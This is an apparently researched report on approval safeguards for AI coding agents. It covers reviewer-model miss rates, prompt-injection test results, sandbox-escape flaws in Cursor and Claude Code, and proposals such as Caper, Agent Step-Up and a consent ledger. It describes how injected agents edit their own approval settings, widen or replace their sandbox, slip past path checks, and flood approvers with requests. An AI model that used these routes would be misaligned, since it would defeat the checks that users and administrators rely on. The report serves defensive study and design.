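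In a test of auto mode with substitute models, GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna was the reviewer. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no approval step. In another 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The runs without approval used a different harness, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference, and Anthropic's own models might do better or worse.

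Giving a reviewer more of the conversation made it block more commands, but it got no better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. When a separate reviewer built for the study received the full dialogue, harm fell to 17.6% of the 102 tasks. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and the reviewer blocked the command in 61.8% of those.

Wu, Chen and colleagues propose Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox with no network access before the reviewer decides. The reviewer receives a short report of the effects, such as which files the command changed and whether it read a password file. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the project to its earlier state. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper, using the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8%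 to 10.0% on SABER.

Caper can report only what happens during the sandbox run, so it could miss a malicious program that detects the sandbox or delays the harm. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

### Tests with planted instructions

For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

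Auto mode contributed little to the zero, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09% with Claude Code's permission checks turned off. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Codex's protections made a larger difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03% in Full Access mode. But that mode removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the difference may not be due to the reviewer alone. The comparison is also limited because Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

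Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's reviewer more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

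Shortly before the August announcement, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Willison. In July, the AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire* showed that planted instructions could get past model reviewers and run an attacker's code. Rehberger's work in August, described in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, showed the same.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and, by his account, called it a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That description is hard to reconcile with Wu's remark, but it closely resembles what Cursor said about its list of allowed commands. Rehberger argues that protection has to come from a sandbox and limits on network access.

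AI Now's finding covered both Claude Code and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that AI Now informed both companies, although the finding fell outside their disclosure policies. The article mentions no reply from either company. OpenAI had already acknowledged in April that its own testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands. It said it was fixing those cases but didn't expect such a system to provide guarantees.

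Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI disagreed with AI Now's claim that the finding undermines the use of agents for defensive security work. Mahammadli blamed a common setup in which one agent reads untrusted material, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a reviewer model to stop it.

Anthropic has since added to the list of actions that the reviewer blocks by default. From version 2.1.257, the list includes using login credentials that belong to the computer rather than to the user's task, and reaching the internet through a hidden route. The documentation doesn't link these changes to either finding. These new blocks also depend on the reviewer recognising what a command will do, which was the weakness that Wu, Chen and colleagues found in their tests.

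## How can approval settings be kept out of an agent's reach?

Neither an agent nor the project it works on should be able to change whatever determines whether the agent must ask for approval. Copilot, Amp and Kiro kept approval settings in files the agent could edit, which broke this rule. The rule is still needed when a reviewer model is used, because an agent that controls the settings may be able to turn the reviewer off.

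The rule covers more than the setting that turns approval requests on or off. Allow rules, hooks, tool-server lists and the scripts they start also affect what runs without a request. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that a company can require Copilot to run certain hooks, which run outside the agent's sandbox. It warns administrators not to point such a hook at a script in the project folder. The agent could edit that script and change what the hook does, even though the company had locked the hook itself.

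A harness can ask the user before the agent edits the files that hold its approval settings, or it can ignore settings that come from places the agent can write to. The operating system can also block these edits, whatever the harness does. Running the agent under a separate account or on a separate machine gives the strongest protection but takes the most work.

### Asking before an edit

Microsoft fixed the Copilot attack by having the tool ask the user for approval. Claude Code does something similar for a list of protected paths that Anthropic publishes. The list covers ten folders and more than 35 file names, including Claude Code's own settings, Git's folder, terminal start-up files and the configuration of common build tools. Many of these files can start a program or change where software is downloaded from. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve edits to protected paths in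 advance.

VS Code's default rule, by contrast, covers dotfiles in general, so it protects even the settings of agents unknown to Microsoft, as long as they follow that naming convention. Claude Code's list includes some files without a leading dot, but not the settings folder of every other agent that might share the project.

Both approaches depend on the harness recognising a protected file however the agent writes its name. Cursor failed to do this when the capitalisation changed, and it fixed two similar flaws on Windows in version 2.0. Windows accepts several spellings of the same path, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64108* describes how some of them got past Cursor's check. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64107*, Cursor also caught one way of disguising a path with forward slashes but missed the same disguise with backslashes. Both Windows flaws, each scored 8.8 for severity,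 meant an injected agent could overwrite a protected file without asking for approval.

A request to approve a settings change stops an attack only if the user refuses it. Claude Code's request can include an option to allow all edits to its settings folder for the rest of the session, so one careless approval may cover many later edits. Terminal commands can also bypass the request, as they can in VS Code.

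Claude Code has a stricter option that refuses such edits instead of asking for approval. When the user or an administrator blocks writes outside the working folders, Claude Code's editing tools can't change settings files in any mode, according to Anthropic. Without this option, bypass mode, which skips nearly all approval requests, lets the agent edit protected files freely. Terminal commands need a separate barrier even when the option is on.

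### Which settings files count?

A harness usually reads settings at several levels, such as the project, the user and the organisation. In Claude Code, a project's starting mode overrides the user's. This helps a team that wants everyone to work the same way, but it also gives a stranger's project some control over approvals.

Anthropic therefore makes exceptions for auto mode and bypass mode, and Claude Code ignores a project's settings if they would start a session in either one. A project can still choose the mode that accepts edits automatically, in which the agent doesn't have to ask before changing most project files or running some commands that move or delete them. Protected paths still get their extra check in that mode. A project can also add allow rules to the user's own because, as Anthropic explains, permission rules from different levels add up instead of replacing each other.

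The newer Copilot harness doesn't accept a project's saved approvals for terminal commands and web addresses, so a hostile project can't supply its own. An injected agent that can write to the user's settings file can still change the approvals there, as happened in the attack on Amp. To prevent that, the settings have to be stored where the user's account can't write.

### What can an administrator lock?

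Claude Code looks for a managed settings file in a system folder (`/etc/claude-code` on Linux) that ordinary accounts normally can't write to. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, this file overrides user and project settings, except in a few cases where a stricter value from a lower level still applies. Developers who administer their own computers should be able to do the same. The method fails if the agent runs with administrator rights or can get them without a password.

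Companies can also deliver the policy from a server. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the policy each time the user signs in, keeps it in memory and refreshes it hourly. An agent therefore has no local settings file to edit. Claude Code also checks hourly, but keeps a copy in the user's settings folder. Anthropic has put that copy on the list of protected files.

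The table compares the main controls in the two products.

| Control | Copilot in VS Code | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Files with extra protection against edits | Dotfiles, files in common system folders and files outside the project | A published list of settings, start-up and build files |
| Project settings that the harness ignores | Saved approvals for terminal commands and web addresses | Auto mode and bypass mode as the starting mode |
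| Skipping all approval requests | An administrator can disable it | An administrator can disable it |
| Approval by a reviewer model | An administrator can disable it | An administrator can disable it |
| Users' own approvals and rules | An administrator can add stricter rules and make VS Code ignore saved tool approvals | An administrator can make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the organisation's |

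GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (June 2026) announced a way for enterprises to prevent Copilot's approval requests from being skipped in VS Code 1.122 and later. VS Code also has an older system of device policies, which override both user and project settings, according to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*.

Codex has a comparable administrator's file, `requirements.toml`. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* covers both this file and Claude Code's. According to Microsoft, Codex running inside VS Code with default settings can edit project files and run routine commands, but needs approval before using the internet or reaching outside the project. Cursor requires approval before its agent overwrites the tool-server list or certain other editor files, according to Cursor's advisories.

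Some of these locks can stop working when an organisation delivers Claude Code policies in several ways, because Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of what the others contain. For example, if a company installs a strict policy file on every computer and someone later sets a single unrelated option in the online console, most of the file stops applying without warning because the console ranks higher. Anthropic offers a setting that combines the sources, and the `/status` command shows which ones Claude Code has skipped.

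Claude Code also doesn't fetch the policy from Anthropic's server if someone has configured it to send model requests to a different address. A company that relies on the online console therefore has good reason to install the file as well. On Windows, a company can also set defaults in a registry entry that the user can write to, but this doesn't protect them from an agent running under the user's account.

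In VS Code, an administrator can mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, but the effect can depend on the harness. In the older harness, which Microsoft is retiring, the user then has to approve every call to that tool. In the newer one, the policy only removes the option to allow everything, so the reviewer model or an approval saved for the session can still let the tool run.

Claude and Codex sessions in VS Code can't enforce Copilot's managed settings. VS Code disables these sessions by default when such settings apply, but administrators can make exceptions since version 1.147. Microsoft warns that the exempted sessions run without Copilot's controls on permissions, sandboxing and tool servers. A company that makes an exception for Claude should therefore also deploy Anthropic's managed settings.

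Even with the approval mode locked, some programs can still start without an approval request. Copilot's managed settings can limit tool servers by command, web address or name. Microsoft recommends using the command or address, because whoever writes the configuration chooses the name. Cursor's MCPoison flaw also came from trusting a name. Another Copilot policy allows only hooks that come from the organisation or from plugins the organisation requires.

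### Blocking the write in the operating system

A harness can inspect the command an agent proposes, but has little control over what the command does once it is running. Suppose a developer has allowed the agent to run the project's tests, and the test program contains a line that changes the approval settings. The harness checks only the test command, not that line. An operating-system rule that blocks changes to the settings file would also apply to the test program and anything it starts.

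This is the main reason that the chip company NVIDIA gives for enforcing restrictions in the operating system. Its AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking AI systems, published its advice in January 2026. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three controls as mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, approved places, so that an agent can't send data out or give an attacker remote access.
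- Block writes outside the project folder, where start-up files and other programs' settings are kept.
- Block writes to configuration files wherever they are, including inside the project.

NVIDIA's rule on configuration files is stricter than the default in VS Code or Claude Code. It allows no approval option for an agent's edits to these files, so the user has to open the file and make the change by hand. This stops an injected agent from changing the settings, even if a tired user would have clicked "allow". For sensitive files outside the project, NVIDIA likewise recommends a company-wide ban that no individual approval can override.

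NVIDIA recommends letting the agent edit other project files without approval and allowing a short list of specific exceptions. The user would have to approve everything else each time. Developers would not be asked about ordinary edits, so they should have more attention for unusual requests. NVIDIA bases this advice on attacks its team has seen in practice but gives no figures on how many attacks the controls stop.

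This rule is inconvenient because developers often ask an agent to write its own standing instructions or set up a hook, and they would have to make those changes themselves. Git needs a more precise rule because it stores hooks and settings in the same folder as the project's history, and blocking the whole folder would stop the agent from committing its work. The rule also has to cover settings files that don't exist yet, which Claude Code's Linux sandbox once failed to do.

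Current sandboxes don't meet all of NVIDIA's requirements by default. VS Code's sandbox covers terminal commands but not every tool, and Microsoft still labels it a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. According to Microsoft, it allows outgoing network connections unless they are restricted. In Claude Code, a command that fails in the sandbox can be retried outside it, and an allow rule can approve the retry without asking the user. A strict mode disables these retries.

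Hooks and tool servers often run outside the sandbox even when the agent's commands run inside it. NVIDIA therefore recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts.

### When the sandbox itself fails

Cursor 2 ran the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox without asking for approval. This reduced the number of requests, but if the sandbox failed, nobody would be asked before a command ran outside it. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) described two flaws that let a prompt-injected agent escape the sandbox.

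Cursor's sandbox let each command write to the folder it ran in, which was normally the project folder. But the model could choose a different folder when it proposed a command, and Cursor added that folder to the permitted locations without checking it. The agent could therefore widen its own sandbox through an ordinary tool call, without changing a settings file. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) records this flaw as CVE-2026-50548.

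The other flaw, CVE-2026-50549, was in Cursor's check on symbolic links, described earlier. It let the agent write to a file when Cursor couldn't determine the file's real location. A check that protects a boundary should refuse such a write.

With either flaw, the agent could replace the program that enforced the sandbox, and its later commands would then run without restrictions. The planted text could come from a web search or a connected tool server, and the user only had to make a harmless request. Keeping the sandbox program where the user's account couldn't write would have stopped the agent from replacing it. The agent could still have changed the user's start-up files, so Cursor also had to correct the checks.

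Both flaws score 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. Ravia's figure of 9.8 is the score under the older version 3.1, as Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) shows for the link flaw. CISA had recorded no exploitation of either flaw when the records came out in June.

Cursor at first rejected Cato's reports, saying its threat model didn't cover the misuse of tool servers. It reopened them after Cato contacted its security team directly, and fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April 2026.

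Wiz used CVE-2026-50549 for its GhostApproval finding in Cursor, while Cato used it for DuneSlide. The text of Cursor's advisory, which MITRE reproduces, shows that the number refers to the flaw Cato reported. It describes a write without approval and gives replacing the sandbox program as an example of the harm, whereas in Wiz's demonstration the user accepted the edit.

The dates also fit, since Cato reported its flaws on 19 February and Wiz reported its own on 27 February. Wiz's *CVE-2026-50549*, an entry in the company's vulnerability database, refers readers to Cato's report for the technical details. Users who installed version 3.0 in April got the fix then. Wiz's timeline dates the fix to 5 June, which is when the CVE number was assigned.

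Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a related flaw in Claude Code. A program inside the sandbox could create a link to a location outside it, and Claude Code's main program, which ran outside the sandbox, would follow the link when it wrote a file. The operating system restricted the agent's commands as intended, but the main program could still write to the forbidden location on the agent's behalf.

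### A separate account or machine

Running the agent on a separate machine, physical or virtual, keeps it away from the developer's personal settings, login keys and start-up files. If a sandbox flaw like Cursor's lets the agent take over that machine, another boundary still protects the developer's own computer. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine where possible, because a sandbox that shares the computer's kernel depends on that kernel having no flaws. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in such isolated environments, with no internet access.

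A separate account on the same computer requires fewer resources, but it needs careful file permissions. On macOS and Linux, an account that can write to a folder can usually replace the files in it, including files it isn't allowed to edit. Making a settings file read-only therefore doesn't protect it if the agent's account can write to the project folder.

Isolation is weaker if developers download the agent's work to their computers without reviewing it, because a hook added by an injected agent may then run there. NVIDIA points out that a malicious hook in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project. An isolated agent can also do damage through any online service whose credentials it holds. Separate Git worktrees give each task its own copy of the project files but don't limit access to the rest of the computer.

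Moving an agent to another machine can also mean that the company's policy no longer applies. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines don't read the managed settings file on the developer's computer, so Anthropic tells administrators to deliver the policy from the server. GitHub notes that coverage of managed settings for Copilot's cloud sessions varies between environments. Teams therefore have to check that the policy applies on the machine where the agent runs.

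### A short audit

A team can find gaps by listing which files the agent can write to, what each file controls, and whether a change takes effect without an approval request. The list should include files that terminal commands can reach, not just those the editing tool can open, and the settings of every other agent that uses the folder. The table shows part of a possible audit for a project that developers open in both VS Code and Claude Code.

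| What the agent might write | What it controls | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| `.vscode/mcp.json` | Which programs VS Code starts as tool servers | Possibly without another request, if the user already trusts the project |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code's permission rules and hooks | In the current session or the next, depending on the setting |
| The project's test script | What an approved test command does | The next time the agent runs the tests |
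| The user's terminal start-up file | Commands that run in every new terminal | The next time the user opens a terminal |

The test script is easy to overlook because it is ordinary source code that the agent may have a good reason to edit. Banning those edits would make the agent much less useful. The team can instead run the tests in a sandbox, or remove the allow rule so that someone has to approve each run.

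The most urgent files to protect are those that the agent can change, and that can then start a program or loosen approvals, all without an approval request. The team can move those settings to a level the agent can't write to, or use the operating system to block the write. If a tool server's program has to stay in the project, the team can at least pin its contents so that a change triggers a new approval request.

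The team should then test the result with harmless changes. For each file, it can ask the agent to add a comment or an unused setting, once with the editing tool and once through a terminal command. After each attempt, the team can open the file to see if it changed. Microsoft likewise advises administrators to try a harmless action that the policy should block and to check what actually ran, because the agent's own account isn't reliable evidence. It recommends repeating the check on remote machines and containers. The check is also worth repeating after a major update or when someone adds another agent, since either can change which files matter.

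## Can a request be made to show exactly what will run?

Preventing the agent from changing the approval settings helps ensure that a request appears. The request must also describe the real action, and the harness must run only that action. Banks face a similar problem with online payments, because malware on a customer's computer could display one payment and send another.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* requires banks to make the customer aware of a payment's amount and payee. The code that confirms the payment works only once and becomes invalid if either detail changes. The bank must also protect the details on the customer's screen from tampering. The regulation calls this "dynamic linking".

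Customers can also keep a list of trusted payees, and the bank may let them pay anyone on it without a new code. But the bank has to authenticate the customer again before it changes the list. Allow rules work similarly for agents, and the flaws in Amp and Kiro let an agent add to its own list without asking.

An agent's actions are harder to describe than payments. An email can have hidden recipients and attachments, and a short command can start a long script. The description may also come from a model that is following an attacker's text, as in Checkmarx's attacks. The proposed remedy, trusted rendering, uses code the agent cannot influence to build the approval request from the actual action.

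### From tool call to execution

In October 2026, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, described a defence called Agent Step-Up (ASU), which combines ideas from several earlier designs. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and planted text leads the agent to add a hidden copy to an attacker. ASU would handle the email in four steps:

1. The agent sends its proposed tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer. The gateway converts the call into an effect description, a standard record of the tool, the kind of effect (such as sending or deleting), every argument, and every recipient, account, file or web address involved.
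2. The gateway builds the approval request from that record and shows it on the user's phone.
3. If the user approves, the phone uses a passkey, a secret key stored on the device, to sign a fingerprint of the record.
4. The gateway executes the record it stored. If the agent sends the call again with different arguments, the gateway refuses it.

The gateway turns a call *q* into an effect description Δ = Canon(*q*) and computes its fingerprint *h* = H(Δ), where H is a cryptographic hash. An approval of *h* can release an action Δ′ only if H(Δ′) = *h*, the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it before.

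The conversion to a standard form, Canon, prevents some of the tricks described earlier. It writes file paths in full, follows symbolic links if the files are on the gateway's own machine, and separates a shell command from its arguments. The gateway rejects any argument that the tool's schema doesn't list. If a tool has no schema, the gateway always asks the user and adds a warning.

The request's title lists every recipient, so the attacker's address appears beside the boss's. The gateway makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values, with a button to expand them. It puts argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section, where they can't be mistaken for the gateway's own labels. It also collapses the agent's explanation under a label that marks it as untrusted.

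Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Tamarin proved that only approved actions run, provided that the user decides from the trusted part of the request, only the user may register a phone, and the page on the phone matches what the phone signs. When the researchers dropped any one of these conditions, Tamarin found an attack. The page must match because a passkey signs a fingerprint of the action without displaying the action itself.

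### What should the fingerprint cover?

As with pinned tools, a fingerprint protects only the details that go into it. Wang tested this with Approval Token, a prototype for Claude Code. When a user grants a permission, a separate program combines seven details into a keyed fingerprint: the person, agent, session, tool and arguments, and the permission's scope and expiry time. It recalculates the fingerprint before each later call and blocks the call if nothing matches.

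Wang replayed recorded runs from the study of Claude Code's binding failures to see which ones the token would have stopped.

| What happened beyond the approval | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A stored rule applied in a later session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An approved test command read another file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
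| An approved commit included an unrelated edit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| The description left out the name of the file | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token also blocked the subagent and the later session in all six live runs. The session result is weaker evidence, because Claude Code doesn't record which session a stored rule came from and Wang had to supply an invented session number. The test shows that the token rejects a mismatched number, but it doesn't reproduce real reuse across two sessions. Wang also hasn't tested whether the token can allow legitimate delegation while blocking illegitimate delegation.

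The unrelated edit got through because every recorded detail matched. The Git hook added it only after the approved command had started, and the token records nothing about hooks. The token blocked only the commit with the extra status check, because its text no longer matched.

Adding the hook to the fingerprint wouldn't have helped either, because the hook was already there when permission was granted and hadn't changed since. Wang concludes that the harness would need to work out what a command will do before the user approves it, and leaves this as an open problem. The prototype was also vulnerable because it kept its secret key in a file that the agent's own account could read.

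*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes EffectGuard, a system that runs a risky action without committing it, shows the user the result, and checks again just before the real execution that the effect hasn't grown. For example, a user might approve an email to a mailing list, and someone might then add an outsider to the list. The tool call would stay the same, but the email would reach one more person.

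In four simulated settings, approving only the tool, the session or the arguments led to broader, unsafe effects in 7.8% of 1,377 proposals from real models. EffectGuard allowed no unsafe effects and blocked no harmless cases. Freezing the whole environment at approval also stopped every unsafe effect, but it blocked harmless actions whenever something irrelevant had changed. A trial run might have revealed the unrelated edit in Wang's commit, but nobody has reported testing this.

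The details that matter also depend on the kind of action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, lists them for several kinds:

- For a change to source code, the fingerprint covers the starting version of the project and the old and new contents of each file.
- For a database command, it covers the parsed command, its parameters, the database's structure, the account's role and what the command may write.
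- For a shell command, it covers the program and its arguments, the folder, the environment settings and the limits imposed by the sandbox.

The same change applied to a different project therefore needs a new authorisation. In 400 coding runs, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action. The agent completed the task safely in 231 runs. Of the rest, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the agent's output and 61 because no rule authorised the effect, so the strictness kept the agent from completing many tasks. In the other 35, an authorised action ran but didn't complete the task. The system checks only whether an effect matches the authorised one, not whether it is desirable.

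### How do existing agent kits compare?

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, the software kits developers use to build agents, and could test eight of them for approval binding. The table shows the results for each kit's specific approval feature.

| Runtime | Could the action change after approval? | Could one approval run twice? | Did it limit floods of requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
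| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | No | Yes, after a rollback | No |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 (code approval) | No | No | Not tested |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | No | Not applicable | No |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Only if someone could write to its session store | Yes, after a rollback | No |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Yes | Yes, after a rollback | No |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Yes | Yes, after a rollback | No |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Yes | Yes, after a rollback | No |
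| CrewAI 1.15.27 (tool-call hook) | Yes, through a later hook | No | Not tested |

A rollback restores the agent's saved state from before the action, including the unused approval. In five of the kits, the model could create 20 pending requests in a single turn. None of the ten kits produced a signed record that an outsider could use to check what the user had approved.

The results for OpenAI, LangGraph and Agno agree with Kumar's, and they show that Agno's fault remained in versions later than those Kumar tested. The remaining two runtimes were smolagents, which has no approval step, and OpenClaw, whose code the researchers read but didn't run. They didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. A developer can close several of these gaps in their own application, so a "yes" in the table describes the kit's default behaviour, not necessarily that of every product built on it.

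Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Google's Agent Payments Protocol both did well at binding approvals to actions, since changing an approved action made the approval invalid. The way requests were displayed was more often the weak point. Google's sample request showed a payee's name while the approval applied to the payee's ID, so two payees with the same name could look identical. MCP's form requests passed on whatever text a server wrote, although the specification tells developers to use a different method for sensitive matters.

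### Does a truthful request lead to better decisions?

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current language models from nine vendors as approvers for the email with the hidden copy. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient but was otherwise accurate. They all refused it when they saw the trusted request, which listed both addresses.

The full test had 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as a large payment the user had really asked for. The models caught 30% of the attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the trusted request. Every model did better with the trusted request, and the weakest caught 90% of the attacks from it. The models had the most trouble with plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped, but still caught 88% of them from the trusted request.

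Showing the models the trusted request also made them refuse 16% of the harmless actions, compared with none when they saw only the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected to dummy text, such as "report placeholder", that the researchers had used for message bodies. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The dummy text doesn't explain the improvement on attacks, because the catch rate would still be 92% if every refused attack where the model mentioned the text counted as a miss.

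The researchers then replayed attacks from AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection benchmark, with a simulated approver that compared each request with the user's task. The agent always claimed to be doing what the user wanted. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% when it saw the trusted request. The attacks that still succeeded used actions, such as fetching a web page, that ASU's rules allowed without approval.

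That approver never misses a difference, so 3% is the best we could expect from a person. Another simulated approver accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, so the trusted request made no difference and attacks still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5%. The 15 language models did about equally well with or without it. Leaving the explanation out therefore seems safer until someone has tested how people respond to it.

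These experiments show that the trusted request contains the information an approver needs. They had no human participants, so they don't show how often a tired developer would use that information.

ASU was much less effective against an agent that kept asking. With no limit on requests, flooding always succeeded against a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked differences. ASU allows one pending request at a time and locks the agent out after three refusals, which lowered the success rate to between 45% and 60%. If the approver has a 20% chance of missing each bad request, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which is within that range.

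Showing the trusted request on a phone made no measurable difference compared with showing it on the agent's own computer. This is unsurprising, because none of the simulated attacks tampered with the computer's display. The phone would matter if an attacker took over the computer, or if someone later needed proof of what the user had approved.

### Commands that software can't explain

Trusted rendering assumes that the software can tell what an action does, which is realistic for an email but often not for a shell command. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls the general goal "consent integrity" and gives it four conditions. Trusted code must build the approval request from the real action, and the request must show everything about the action that matters for security. The agent must be unable to alter or answer the request, and no other action may run under the approval.

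No program can always show everything that matters, because some commands start software whose effects can't be worked out in advance. Weng proposes marking such commands as "uninspectable" and asking the user whether to run them, instead of letting them through because nothing looked wrong. The user at least learns that the software can't determine what the command will do.

Weng's prototype decodes disguised commands and reads any script that a command would run. It also records which files came from the internet and warns the user if the agent later tries to run one. Weng tested it on a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. Of 1,330 commands, the prototype identified a specific danger in 405 and marked 792 as uninspectable. The other 133 (10%) passed without an approval request, and all of them used programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools.

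In a second catalogue of 28,798 examples of normal use, the prototype marked 87% as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on the trusted list. Only about 4% would have run without a request. Adding programs to the list would reduce interruptions but let more misuse through. Judging by how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped noticing danger, few people would read that many requests carefully.

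The 87% probably overstates the burden on a developer. The catalogue covers more than 6,500 tools and gives obscure ones about as much weight as common ones, while most developers use a small number of tools repeatedly. Weng assumed, but did not build, the parts that would stop an agent from bypassing the prototype or tampering with its requests. Caper, described earlier, avoids some of the guesswork by running each command in a sandbox first.

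### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A request can be complete and accurate yet hide a problem in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient, tool and file name are all correct, but sending the file breaks the user's rule.

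The proposed Cumulative Consent Ledger keeps its own record of what the agent does and where each file's contents came from. If the agent makes a file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file's recorded history *L*(*z*′) includes the histories of all the inputs: *L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ). The approval request quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user can open the recorded steps that support this statement.

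Unlike Kodathala and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues tested their requests on people. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of request and gave each person 12 decisions, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
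| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either the ledger or the log, so a single sentence about the consequence may not be enough in those cases.

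People also needed about twice as long with the ledger as with a short description, which would add up over a session with dozens of requests. Real users would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they would have less reason to stay alert.

Hossain and colleagues also used the ledger's records to block actions automatically. They tested an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in 120 runs with planted attacks. The agent carried out unsafe actions in 52 runs without the block and six with it. The number of harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120.

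The block depends on complete records. When Hossain and colleagues removed some records, the system caught 64% of violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. It also completed fewer harmless tasks, because it blocked any action whose history it couldn't establish. The researchers suggest sending those uncertain cases to the user, with a note of what is missing.
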